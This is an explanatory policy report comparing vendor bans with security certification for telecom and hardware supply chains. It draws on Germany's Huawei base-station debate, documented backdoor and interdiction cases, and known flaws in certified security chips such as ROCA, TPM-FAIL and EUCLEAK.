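The plan attracted wider attention in November 2026, when the newspaper Handelsblatt and the technology site Golem reported on it. According to dasTECHNO's summary of their reports, *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), the regulator's reasons are that base stations perform central security and control functions, that a fault could cause outages beyond a single region, and that operators must protect base stations from influence by foreign states. An interior ministry spokesman told Handelsblatt that a turning point in security policy required a comprehensive reassessment. The ministry also wants to keep critical components from potentially unreliable manufacturers out of 6G from the beginning, according to Semlali's *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois dans ses réseaux* (2026).

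All the network operators told the regulator that the change was disproportionate. Telekom warned that the change would put service quality at risk, and Huawei argued that the regulator should not add base station functions to the list wholesale. According to Semlali, Chinese suppliers deliver base stations as integrated systems, and operators can't always combine their parts with another manufacturer's. Replacing one part may therefore mean replacing the whole station, which helps explain why the operators objected.

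Eco is probably right that base stations work much as they did when the regulator wrote the first list, but that doesn't show the list was correct. Rühlig argues that 5G moves sensitive operations out of the core and towards the edge of the network, so the old distinction between a sensitive core and a harmless edge no longer holds. Huawei's narrower objection is stronger, because a regulator that assessed each function separately might conclude that the software controlling a station is critical but its power supply is not. The 2024 contracts already make a similar distinction for management systems.

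As of early November the regulator had not adopted the catalogue or set a date for doing so, and there was no sign of a decision by early December. Adoption would bring base stations under the rules for critical components, including certification, and the interior ministry could then prohibit particular manufacturers' products. Adoption alone would not ban Huawei or ZTE. The deadline for operators to replace equipment is still undecided. ZTE's certified base station might need the same kind of certificate it already has, for a newer version, and then be removed from the network anyway.

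In November 2026, Telekom also urged the German government to oppose the EU's planned cybersecurity law (Seyfferth, 2026, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*). Pressure to exclude Chinese components is growing too. In June, after a fault in the railway radio system brought Deutsche Bahn to a standstill, security politicians called for banning them from critical infrastructure (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Forderungen nach Verbot chinesischer Teile in kritischer Infrastruktur*).

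### Did certification fail?

There is no public evidence that certification failed as a technical check, and nobody has shown that a product with a BSI certificate contained a backdoor. But this is weak evidence of success, because the public would not necessarily know about a failure. When members of parliament asked in 2026 about security incidents and vulnerability reports involving Huawei components in German mobile networks, the government refused to answer even in classified form, saying the information could reveal what German intelligence services can detect. An independent body or a public authority must also check the large operators every two years, including whether they have met any duty to use certified components, but the government treats the results as the operators' business secrets.

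Germany never adopted most of what a strict assurance regime would involve. It let operators build their 5G networks without waiting for certificates, and it has no general rule requiring each update to be examined before installation. BSI's checks of operators include document reviews, interviews, site visits and a search for exposed points of attack. These checks can uncover careless management, but they are not designed to establish whether the software in a base station matches reviewed source code. Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei products at least attempted that comparison.

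In 2023 the interior ministry began to act against Huawei and ZTE. The law allowed it to do so even though the certification programme had found no known backdoor. In 2024 the Chancellery and the ministry for digital affairs and transport blocked the wider removal that other ministries wanted. Their reasons were costs, coverage and legal risk, and neither their decision nor the interior ministry's depended on a laboratory result.

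Even a much stricter certification programme would probably not have satisfied the interior ministry. Germany would still have depended on Huawei for maintenance, spare parts and the next release, even if BSI had tested every base station and update. The operators could have reduced that dependence by buying more base stations from Ericsson or Nokia while they were building the networks. In its list of March 2019, the government had told them to use several manufacturers, but the list was not binding.

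## Which attacks does each approach stop?

As Germany's experience showed, certification and a ban address different dangers. The table below compares four measures that a government or large buyer could take against the five sources of danger and the withdrawal of maintenance:

- a vendor ban
- product certification
- physical sampling of a few units in a laboratory
- checks on every delivered unit, which must leave it working. The buyer's staff inspect the seals and parts, compare the firmware with a reference copy, and have the device prove its identity with a secret key stored in one of its chips.

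"Prevents" means the attack can't succeed if people carry out the measure properly. "Reduces" means the measure makes the attack harder or gives the buyer some chance of noticing it.

| Danger | Vendor ban | Product certification | Physical sampling | Checks on every unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker acts for a hostile state | Prevents, if the maker is listed | Reduces | Reduces | Does not touch |
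| Insider at an honest maker | Does not touch | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Break-in at a maker or parts supplier | Does not touch | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Interdiction | Does not touch | Does not touch | Reduces | Reduces |
| Accidental flaw | Reduces | Reduces | Does not touch | Reduces |
| Withdrawal of maintenance | Prevents, if the maker is listed | Does not touch | Does not touch | Does not touch |

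Only a ban can prevent any of these dangers outright, and only when they come from a company on the list, because a buyer with none of that company's equipment has nothing it could sabotage or stop repairing. "Reduces" can mean anything from a good chance of catching an attack to a very poor one.

### Makers that answer to a state

A maker can build a hidden remote-control program into its products. One was discovered in 2026 in routers from the Chinese company ZBT, also called Zbtlink. It is in every firmware version the company has published, according to *CVE-2026-66747 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of security flaws. The program has full control of the router and runs under a name that makes it look like part of the operating system. About every 35 seconds it tries to contact a fixed server, and it carries out any command it receives.

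The security company VulnCheck also found a different backdoor in older ZBT routers. Over four days in August 2026, it counted 203 of these routers in 22 countries that were exposed to the internet, where anyone who found one could take it over.

According to DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026), there is no public evidence that anyone used the remote-control program against customers. In a report by the website FODMAP Everyday, the maker says the code was for customer maintenance. A VulnCheck researcher replies that the company's own startup script launched the program on twenty models for years. The program had a disguised name, so it is unlikely to have got into every version by accident. But a company that wanted an easy way to repair its customers' routers could have built much the same program as a spy agency would, and neither account shows that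 the Chinese government was involved.

A ban on ZBT would have kept these routers out if officials had recognised them, but one of the routers the researchers tested was sold on Amazon under another brand. Certification would probably have worked too, because a laboratory that connected one to a test network should have seen it try to reach the server within a minute. A more careful maker would leave the backdoor out of the version it sends to the laboratory and add it in a later update, so certification only reduces this danger.

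Physical sampling helps if someone other than the suspect supplied the design. When a hostile firm only assembles boards for another company, a laboratory can compare the boards with that company's design files. If the hostile firm also designed the board, the backdoor can be part of the design, and the boards will match it. Checks on every unit also fail in this case, because the seals are intact, the firmware has the maker's genuine signature, and the reference unit contains the same backdoor.

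Only a ban helps in the last row of the table, because inspecting a product can't make its maker send the next update. A ban avoids dependence on the makers it lists but not on permitted ones, which is why Deutsche Telekom stockpiled Huawei parts in case American sanctions interrupted supply. Banning a product already in use can also cause the same harm, as when officials cut off Kaspersky's updates to American customers.

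A ban also depends on officials knowing who controls the maker. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines for governments and armies. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020). The company used Swiss neutrality as a selling point and sold to more than 100 countries, Swissinfo reports. Its customers included Iran, India and Pakistan, according to SecurityWeek.

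A country that banned American and German suppliers could still have bought from Crypto AG, and might have chosen it because it was Swiss. The Swiss authorities did not protect buyers. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) summarises a parliamentary committee's finding that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew from 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned the company, used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages, and did not tell the responsible minister. Switching to a competitor might not have helped much either. According to SecurityWeek, the intelligence researcher Erich Schmidt-Eenboom says the CIA used its share of the profits to buy rival companies and give Crypto AG a near-monopoly.

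Certification might have worked better here than a rule about the vendor's nationality. The weakness was in the encryption, so an expert with the complete design would have had a reasonable chance of finding it. But many of these governments presumably bought their machines abroad because they had few such experts.

### Insiders who steal, smuggle or tamper

Most recent prosecutions of insiders at chip and server makers concern theft or smuggling. In August 2025, for example, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process. Stolen designs might help an attacker plan an implant, but the theft doesn't change the customers' chips.

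The biggest smuggling case involves Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against him, along with a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office and an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and sent large numbers of them to China without a licence. Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Supermicro said the indictment named neither the company nor its chief executive (Gerut, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, 2026).

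Nobody in this case is accused of altering a server, but the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but didn't work, to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a visit by US government inspectors, two men allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the dummies. If this is true, an inspector who compares stickers with a delivery list learns very little. The inspector would have to switch on each server and have it prove its identity with its secret key.

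A separate and older claim about Supermicro does concern tampering. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for tiny spy chips to be added to Supermicro's server boards at subcontractors' factories in China, and that the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and other companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied it, and Supermicro said an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Such an implant is technically possible, but these reports are not good evidence that anyone has built one.

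Prosecutors seem never to have publicly charged an employee of a chip or server maker with hiding an implant in its products. The closest examples involve software. In March 2025 an American jury convicted Davis Lu, a former developer at the power equipment maker Eaton, of planting code that attacked the company rather than its customers. The code locked thousands of Lu's colleagues out of Eaton's network when the company closed Lu's account.

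The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool found on many Linux computers, targeted users. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a helpful volunteer on the project, earned the right to publish new versions, and then hid the backdoor in two of them.

A ban does not stop an insider at a permitted company from tampering with its products. Certification reduces the danger, because evaluators may find the altered code or notice that one engineer can release a product without anyone else's approval. Sampling can reveal a change made in the factory, but not one that the insider put into the design. Checks on every unit are most useful when the insider altered only some units, since those will differ from the reference.

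### Break-ins at trusted makers

Outsiders can also get malicious code into an honest company's products. In December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues took the software apart and found that the unknown attackers had made two changes. One let anyone with a certain password log in as an administrator. The other altered a single constant, which let an eavesdropper decrypt customers' private connections through the firewalls.

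ScreenOS made its encryption keys with a random number generator called Dual EC. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step it has a secret number s. It calculates sQ to produce its output, which others may see, and sP to produce its next secret number. This is safe as long as nobody knows how P and Q are related. But someone who chooses Q can arrange to know a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying the output by d then gives:

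d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This is the generator's next secret, so the eavesdropper can work out the keys that follow. The attackers replaced Juniper's Q with another, presumably because they knew the matching d.

In the altered code, one long, random-looking number had replaced another. A reviewer who compared the two versions would have seen the change, but would have understood it only by asking why the number was different. The altered constant had been in released versions since 2012. In their slides, Checkoway and colleagues quote Juniper's statement that it discovered the problem during an internal code review.

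Reading the source code would have helped even less against the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers altered the company's program during compilation. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed the infected update in 2020, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies. The malicious code waited up to two weeks before contacting its controllers and stayed inactive if it detected certain security tools, so a laboratory that tested the update for a week might have seen nothing unusual.

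Juniper and SolarWinds are American companies, so no plausible American ban would have excluded them. Certification could have helped in both cases, but only if evaluators had examined every release and, for SolarWinds, rebuilt the program from its source. Customers who checked the signature on each delivered copy would have missed both attacks, because the signatures were genuine.

Physical sampling and unit checks are more useful when attackers slip bad parts into a supplier's stock. A laboratory can compare the parts with their design, and the buyer's staff may notice a chip that doesn't match the parts list. Comparing products with the company's own reference copy would not have revealed the changes at Juniper or SolarWinds.

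### Equipment opened in transit

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In an internal newsletter from June 2010, an NSA manager explained how staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to surveillance targets, installed implants called beacons, resealed the boxes and sent them on, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014). A photograph showed a team opening a Cisco box.

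Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, quotes a fuller version of the document. It describes a beacon that contacted the NSA only after several months, which gave the agency a way to explore the customer's network. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping some equipment to fake addresses to make it harder for an interceptor to identify a target's crate.

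A ban on foreign suppliers wouldn't have protected Cisco's American customers, because Cisco is American and had not approved the tampering. A foreign government that banned Cisco might not have been safe either. *HEADWATER* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a leaked NSA catalogue that lists an implant for certain Huawei routers. NSA staff could send the implant over the internet and install it with an upgrade command, so they didn't need Huawei's help or even access to a shipment. Excluding a country's suppliers stops its government from attacking a buyer through them, but governments can also attack equipment made by other countries' companies.

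Certification does not stop interdiction because the laboratory examines a different unit from the one the attacker intercepts. Sampling does very little to stop an attacker who alters a single server, because a small sample will almost certainly miss it.

Checking every unit is the best of the four measures here, but it is hard to say how well it would have worked against the NSA. Checking the seals might have failed, because NSA staff resealed the boxes. Measuring power use or network traffic on arrival might have missed a beacon that stayed silent for months. Comparing the firmware with a reference copy would have been more promising, unless the implant was in a chip that the check didn't read. Cisco reviewed the allegations and found no information in them about specific products or implant techniques, so outsiders can't tell which check would have found the beacons.

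### Ordinary flaws in permitted equipment

State attackers often don't need an implant. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine large American telecoms and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians. The American agencies that investigated, and partners in 12 other countries, published their findings in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025).

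The attackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and the agencies had seen no use of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. The agencies cautioned that they still lacked important information about how the attackers first got in. Their list of exploited flaws covers products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, all American companies. One of the Cisco flaws had been public since 2018. Once inside a router, the attackers changed its settings to allow connections from their own addresses, copied passing traffic and opened hidden connections.

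Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that in June 2022 a study commissioned by the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA withheld the study for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the attacks. Standards might well have helped, especially if they had forced companies to fix known flaws. But the attackers did not get in through one weakness the study identified, an old protocol called SS7. Former officials told Gallagher that the attackers used it only for some early reconnaissance.

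American regulators had restricted Chinese telecoms companies before the attacks became public. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC refused or revoked licences for three state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, but it did not make them remove their equipment from American data centres. In August 2026 *Stranger Pings*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, concluded that the carriers had remained "deeply embedded" in the American internet. About a quarter of the transmission equipment in China Telecom's US network still came from Huawei.

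The committee argues that this presence could have helped Salt Typhoon. Over four days in September 2024, China Mobile's international network appeared at least 192 times on internet routes to servers linked to the attackers. The committee doesn't claim that the carrier's staff knew about the attacks. Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) say the accusations lack a factual basis. The routing data is weak evidence of involvement, since a large carrier is on the route to many servers. The finding about the equipment is more solid. A ban on selling a service can leave the supplier's hardware in place, so officials who want the hardware removed have to require that explicitly.

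Other attacks follow a similar pattern. In October 2026 researchers at Cisco and the telecoms company Lumen linked attacks exploiting a zero-day in Cisco's networking software to a covert relay network used by another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon (Kovacs, 2026, *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network*). Attackers may not need a programming flaw. In July 2026 agencies from 12 countries warned that Russian state hackers were getting into routers with weak management passwords (Maundrill, 2026, *Russian State Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers Worldwide*).

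Of the "reduces" ratings in the table, the ban's rating in this row is the weakest. If a maker's home country requires early reports of vulnerabilities, banning that maker's equipment denies the country's government a head start in exploiting its flaws. But the replacement equipment also has flaws, and Salt Typhoon entered through equipment that an American ban would have allowed.

Certification can do more, because evaluators may find a flaw before the product goes on sale. Certification would have helped less against flaws that the makers had already fixed, because a fix protects only the operators who install it. Physical sampling doesn't help here, because a chip can match a flawed design perfectly. Checks on every unit can catch old firmware or a factory password on arrival, but not a flaw that researchers discover three years later.

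The table leaves out monitoring a network after installation, which worked for T-Mobile. Its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity, found intruders early and largely avoided a widespread breach. The security chief and three colleagues then cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre near Seattle, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

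### Why nobody should count the cases

The public only knows about attacks that someone discovered or leaked, and some kinds are much easier to discover than others. These cases therefore don't establish that hardware implants are rare or that ordinary flaws are the greater danger.

Suppose that in one year attackers carry out 100 intrusions through software flaws and plant 100 hardware implants. Defenders discover 50 of the intrusions but only two of the implants. Someone who counts the cases on the public record would think that intrusions are 25 times as common, although the true numbers are equal.

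These detection rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect the real ones to differ too. An intruder who logs in to a router and copies traffic leaves traces that a defender can look for, whereas an implant that waits for a rare signal may leave none. Few buyers have the microscopes or design files to search for the implant itself.

Chance also plays a large part in whether attacks are discovered. SolarWinds' customers learned of the attack because one of them, the security company FireEye, was investigating a breach of its own network. The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Crypto AG's owners kept much of their secret for decades, until journalists obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation.

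Leaks also skew public knowledge of who carries out these attacks. Much of what the public knows about interdiction comes from one American contractor's documents. Nobody has leaked a comparable collection from Chinese or Russian intelligence, so the lack of similar photographs from those countries is weak evidence that their agencies don't open shipments too.

The cases still show which attacks are possible and which measures would have stopped them. The Cisco interceptions prove that a state can tamper with an honest company's products between factory and customer, even if it has happened only a few times. But a buyer can't estimate the chance of receiving an altered server by dividing the known cases by the number of servers sold.

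### What has to accompany a ban

Supporters of bans can reply that this comparison is unfair, because nobody designed bans to stop insiders or interdiction. The European Commission's drafters, for instance, left technical risks to certification. A ban can still be worth having for the threats it was designed to address.

This is a good defence of having a ban, but it doesn't justify relying on one. Once a government has excluded the listed companies, a hostile state that wants to get into a network has to use the equipment that remains, and Salt Typhoon showed how well that can work. A ban therefore needs other measures aimed at permitted suppliers:

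- Operators install security fixes promptly, change factory passwords and monitor their networks for intruders.
- Someone independent compiles each important firmware release and compares it with the version the maker ships.
- The buyer checks every delivered unit against a reference, and has each device prove its identity instead of trusting the label.
- Officials keep investigating who really controls the permitted makers, including those from neutral or friendly countries.

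Operators should probably begin with security fixes and passwords, because attackers are known to exploit ordinary flaws, the fixes often already exist, and operators can install them without asking anyone to open a chip. Ordinary flaws also dominate the public record, but this recommendation doesn't depend on that, since the record could be misleading.

A ban can also make the unit checks more useful by excluding makers that may be working for a hostile state. When a server matches the maker's reference copy, the buyer learns only that it is what the maker intended, which doesn't protect against a hostile maker. But if the buyer has good reason to trust the maker, a match is evidence that nobody altered the checked parts in transit.

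## When does either approach give false reassurance?

A safeguard gives false reassurance when people think it removes more risk than it does, especially if they then drop other precautions. Certified security chips are a useful example because outside researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in them. These chips create secret keys and use them to sign messages. They are found in passports, login tokens and many computers, where they are called Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). A server can use its TPM to prove its identity and report which software it started. An attacker who works out the TPM's key can make an impostor pass that check.

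| | ROCA | TPM-FAIL | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Infineon | STMicroelectronics, Intel | Infineon |
| Common Criteria level | EAL5+ | EAL4+ (STMicroelectronics) | Up to EAL6+ |
| Flaw present since | 2012 or earlier | 2018 or earlier | About 2010 |
| Maker learned of it from researchers | February 2017 | February and May 2019 | April 2024 |
| What an attacker needs | The public key | Timings of many signatures | A few minutes with the opened device |

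### Three flaws in certified chips

The ROCA flaw affected RSA keys. To make one, a chip picks two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product. The key is safe as long as nobody can work back from the product to the primes. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), showed that Infineon's software library built every prime p in the same way:

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

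M is a known number, the product of the first few dozen or few hundred primes, so only k and a are secret. A 256-bit prime built this way contains just 99 bits of randomness. *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis* (Svenda, 2025) reports that, as a result, one rented processor core could recover the primes of a common 2,048-bit key in about 140 years, compared with more than six quadrillion years for a properly random key. Attackers could shorten that time by splitting the work among thousands of cores.

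The researchers had no access to the library's code. They worked out the formula from odd statistical patterns in a large collection of keys. Svenda, one of the discoverers, estimates that one to two billion chips were affected, including 25–30% of the world's TPMs. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) notes that the chip hardware itself was not affected, so a laboratory that photographed the circuits would have found nothing wrong.

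CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, reports that Microsoft, HP, Lenovo and others issued updates. Smartcards were harder to fix because many store the library in read-only memory. In Estonia, about 55% of a sample of 130,152 citizens had vulnerable identity-card keys. The authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new digital credentials, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

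TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK concern another kind of signature, called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and publishes two numbers, r and s:

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here d is the private key, h is a digest of the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod n

The chip must therefore reveal nothing about k, even through the time it takes to sign. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found that an STMicroelectronics TPM signed slightly faster when k began with a run of zeros. They timed about 40,000 signatures in 80 minutes, picked out the fast ones and calculated the key. They recovered the key from Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware, after about 1,250 signatures. They could also attack it over a local network in about five hours.

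Evaluators had certified the STMicroelectronics chip against a template that explicitly required protection from timing attacks. Intel released a firmware fix in November 2019. STMicroelectronics sent the researchers an updated chip, and they confirmed that it resisted the attack.

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found that the time Infineon's chips took to calculate k⁻¹ varied. Infineon had multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too short. An attacker who opens the device can hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes and later recover the key. Roche estimates that the equipment costs about €10,000.

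The vulnerable library had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations since 2010, all at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. Infineon wrote a patch within about three months of hearing from Roche, but owners can't install it on most chips already in use. Yubico, which used the library in its popular login tokens, switched to its own code in May 2024, but older tokens remain vulnerable. Roche advises people to keep using them because they protect well against fake login pages and the attack is difficult.

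### How often do certified products have known flaws?

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) looked beyond the three well-known failures to measure how common such flaws are. Their software collected the 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates on the official Common Criteria portal, then looked for the products in the US government's database of security flaws. It found at least one known flaw in 88 of the products with active certificates (5%) and 274 of those with archived ones (7%).

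These shares probably understate the failure rate, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. Of those, 362, or 53%, had a known flaw. That figure probably overstates the rate, because products often enter the database when someone reports a flaw in them. Smartcard makers rarely use the database, so the researchers left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis.

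About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified, and 41% before. A maker may have fixed an older flaw before the evaluation, but the public documents often don't show whether it did. In one case, the maker took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified.

The study does offer some support for certification. Products with a higher assurance level had about as many known flaws as others, but the flaws tended to be less severe. The rank correlation between assurance level and severity was −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The correlation between depth of vulnerability testing and severity was −0.34. Thorough evaluation may have reduced the severity, but products submitted for a high level may also be simpler or come from more careful makers. Janovsky and colleagues did not compare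 flaw rates in certified and uncertified products, so they can't show how much safer certification makes a product.

### Why evaluators miss flaws

Sometimes the evaluation leaves out an important part of the product. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluators assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network, so they probably never tested the camera's network connection. Some makers also responded to newly discovered flaws by arguing that these lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons in documents that the public can't read.

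Certificates also cover only specific versions of a product. When Roche published the attack in September 2024, the patched Infineon library did not yet have a certificate, as far as Roche knew. A buyer who insisted on a certified Infineon library would have had to choose a vulnerable one.

Laboratories have a conflict of interest because the companies whose products they judge pay them. *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts* (2018) cites earlier investigations that found manufacturers often prefer lenient laboratories, and warns that strict laboratories might lose customers. Janovsky and colleagues think this gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. The certifying body's review limits but doesn't remove the problem.

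Money doesn't explain EUCLEAK very convincingly, though. The evaluators may have shared a blind spot with most other experts. The flaw was in a calculation called the extended Euclidean algorithm. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it, and quotes a 2020 paper that described it as "considered safe" in a similar use. Roche also calls the evaluation laboratories highly skilled, and needed two years of intermittent work to complete the attack, including a period when the project was officially over.

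This also makes the 80 evaluations weaker evidence of security than they seem. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, and it keeps its methods and results confidential. If every evaluator makes the same wrong assumption, later evaluations are no more likely to find the flaw than the first.

Functional tests are a poor way to find this kind of flaw. A key with the ROCA flaw signs and encrypts correctly, so a laboratory that checked only that would pass it. Reading the code might have helped, but *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study, found that evaluators often prefer not to use material such as source code. Nemec and colleagues say Infineon supplied the ROCA library only in compiled form, even for certification. Roche, writing about a different flaw, says evaluation laboratories do have access to the source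 code of Infineon's library. It is unclear how much of the ROCA code evaluators read.

Nemec and colleagues also criticise the scoring system, which gives a product credit if its design would be hard for attackers to obtain. This gives makers a reason to keep designs secret, which delays outsiders who might find mistakes, and outsiders found all three of these flaws.

### What accidental flaws imply about implants

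None of these researchers accuses a maker of planting a flaw. Nemec and colleagues think Infineon most likely chose its formula to speed up key generation.

Still, the cases give little reason to rely on certification to catch implants. If evaluators missed mistakes that nobody was trying to hide, they would probably also miss a deliberate weakness of the same kind from a maker who knew their methods. With ROCA, for example, researchers could recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds because Infineon used the number 65537 in every prime. A saboteur could have made the keys harder to recognise, since according to Nemec and colleagues, a minor change, such as using different numbers, would have hidden this pattern without necessarily making the keys safe.

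The comparison is much weaker for other kinds of implant. A weak key looks like any other key, whereas a laboratory could easily have noticed ZBT's routers contacting their server. So a laboratory that is bad at finding weak cryptography could still be good at finding crude backdoors.

The cases also can't show what share of hidden weaknesses evaluators catch, because the public usually doesn't hear about a flaw that a laboratory finds and the maker fixes before the product goes on sale. And accidental flaws don't show how often anyone tries to insert an implant.

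### How certifiers have responded

After Roche's report, BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI said it was still analysing other products with Infineon's chips and libraries. It expected manufacturers using certified parts to tell their customers about updates, and acknowledged that some products might need other ways of managing the risk.

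Warnings can take a long time to travel down such a chain. Janovsky and colleagues describe how, in June 2017, an affected Austrian company notified EU countries of the ROCA flaw. The notice named two certified products but not Infineon, the maker of the vulnerable chip. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same library, and the Estonian government learned only in early September that it had a problem. Starting from the flaw's entry in the US database, the researchers' software later found 16 affected certificates and another 119 that referred to them.

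Recent reforms address some of the causes of false reassurance. Version 2.0 of BSI NESAS includes a vulnerability assessment, which is an improvement on checking only required functions. It doesn't guarantee that flaws will be found, since EUCLEAK went undetected through years of vulnerability testing at the highest levels. BSI also lets evaluators adapt the tests to a product's security features. This should save time, but it could leave gaps if evaluators pay too little attention to other functions.

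The industry association Eurosmart announced new evaluation templates for security chips in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026). Infineon, STMicroelectronics, NXP and Thales sponsored the development of one of them. These companies know the attacks on their chips well, but it is uncomfortable that they pay for the template evaluators will use to judge their products. The next version is due to include requirements from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

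Researchers want larger changes. Moghimi and colleagues recommend an evaluation process that keeps evolving as new attacks appear. Janovsky and colleagues want laboratories to automate at least some tests and publish the results. They also want makers to explain publicly why they consider a flaw irrelevant. Publishing the test results seems especially promising because outsiders could then see what nobody had checked.

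### When a weak test leaves a buyer worse off

Even a weak test lowers the risk a little if the buyer changes nothing else, but it can raise the risk if the buyer relies on the result and drops a better precaution. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a product has a probability p of containing an implant, and a test detects a share d of implants without ever failing a clean product. Clean products pass with a probability of 1 − p in total, and products with an undetected implant add p(1 − d). Together these make 1 − pd, so the chance that a product contains an implant after it has passed is:

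p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 5% of products contain an implant, then 50 out of 1,000 do. A test that detects 10% of implants catches five, and 45 of the 995 products that pass (4.5%) still contain one. A test that detects 60% catches 30, and 20 of the 970 products that pass (2.1%) still contain one.

Now suppose the buyer could also monitor its network, and that monitoring would stop 30% of implants before they did any harm.

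| Precautions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Weak test only (d = 10%) | 4.5% |
| Monitoring only | 3.5% |
| Weak test and monitoring | 3.2% |
| Strong test only (d = 60%) | 2.1% |
| Strong test and monitoring | 1.4% |

A buyer who introduces the weak test and stops monitoring raises their risk from 3.5% to 4.5%, even though the test is accurate and the certificate is genuine. With these numbers, a test has to detect about 31% of implants to make up for the lost monitoring.

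The rows that combine both precautions are based on the assumption that monitoring detects implants that pass the test as well as it detects others. This may be too optimistic, because an implant that passes a laboratory test may also be harder to detect in a network.

Nobody knows d for deliberate implants, so a buyer can't calculate whether a certificate makes up for dropping a precaution. Keeping the precaution is safer. Testing is still worthwhile despite the uncertainty, since both tests in the table reduce the risk if the buyer keeps monitoring.

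### Can a ban make buyers careless?

The same reasoning applies to bans. Suppose again that the risk is 5%, and that suppliers on the banned list account for a fifth of it. The ban lowers the risk to 4%. If the buyer then stops monitoring because it believes the dangerous suppliers are gone, its risk is higher than the 3.5% it would have had with monitoring and no ban. With both, the risk would be 2.8%.

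In this example, a ban makes up for lost monitoring only if it removes more than 30% of the risk. Supporters of bans may well think the real share is much higher, and they could be right about equipment that depends on constant updates from a hostile state's company. But a state that loses one route may use another, so a ban may remove less risk than the banned supplier seemed to pose.

Buyers could treat a supplier's absence from a ban list as approval, although officials may never have examined its products. A European or American ban on Chinese suppliers would also have left in place the three flaws in products from Infineon, which is German, Intel, which is American, and STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian company with its headquarters in Switzerland.

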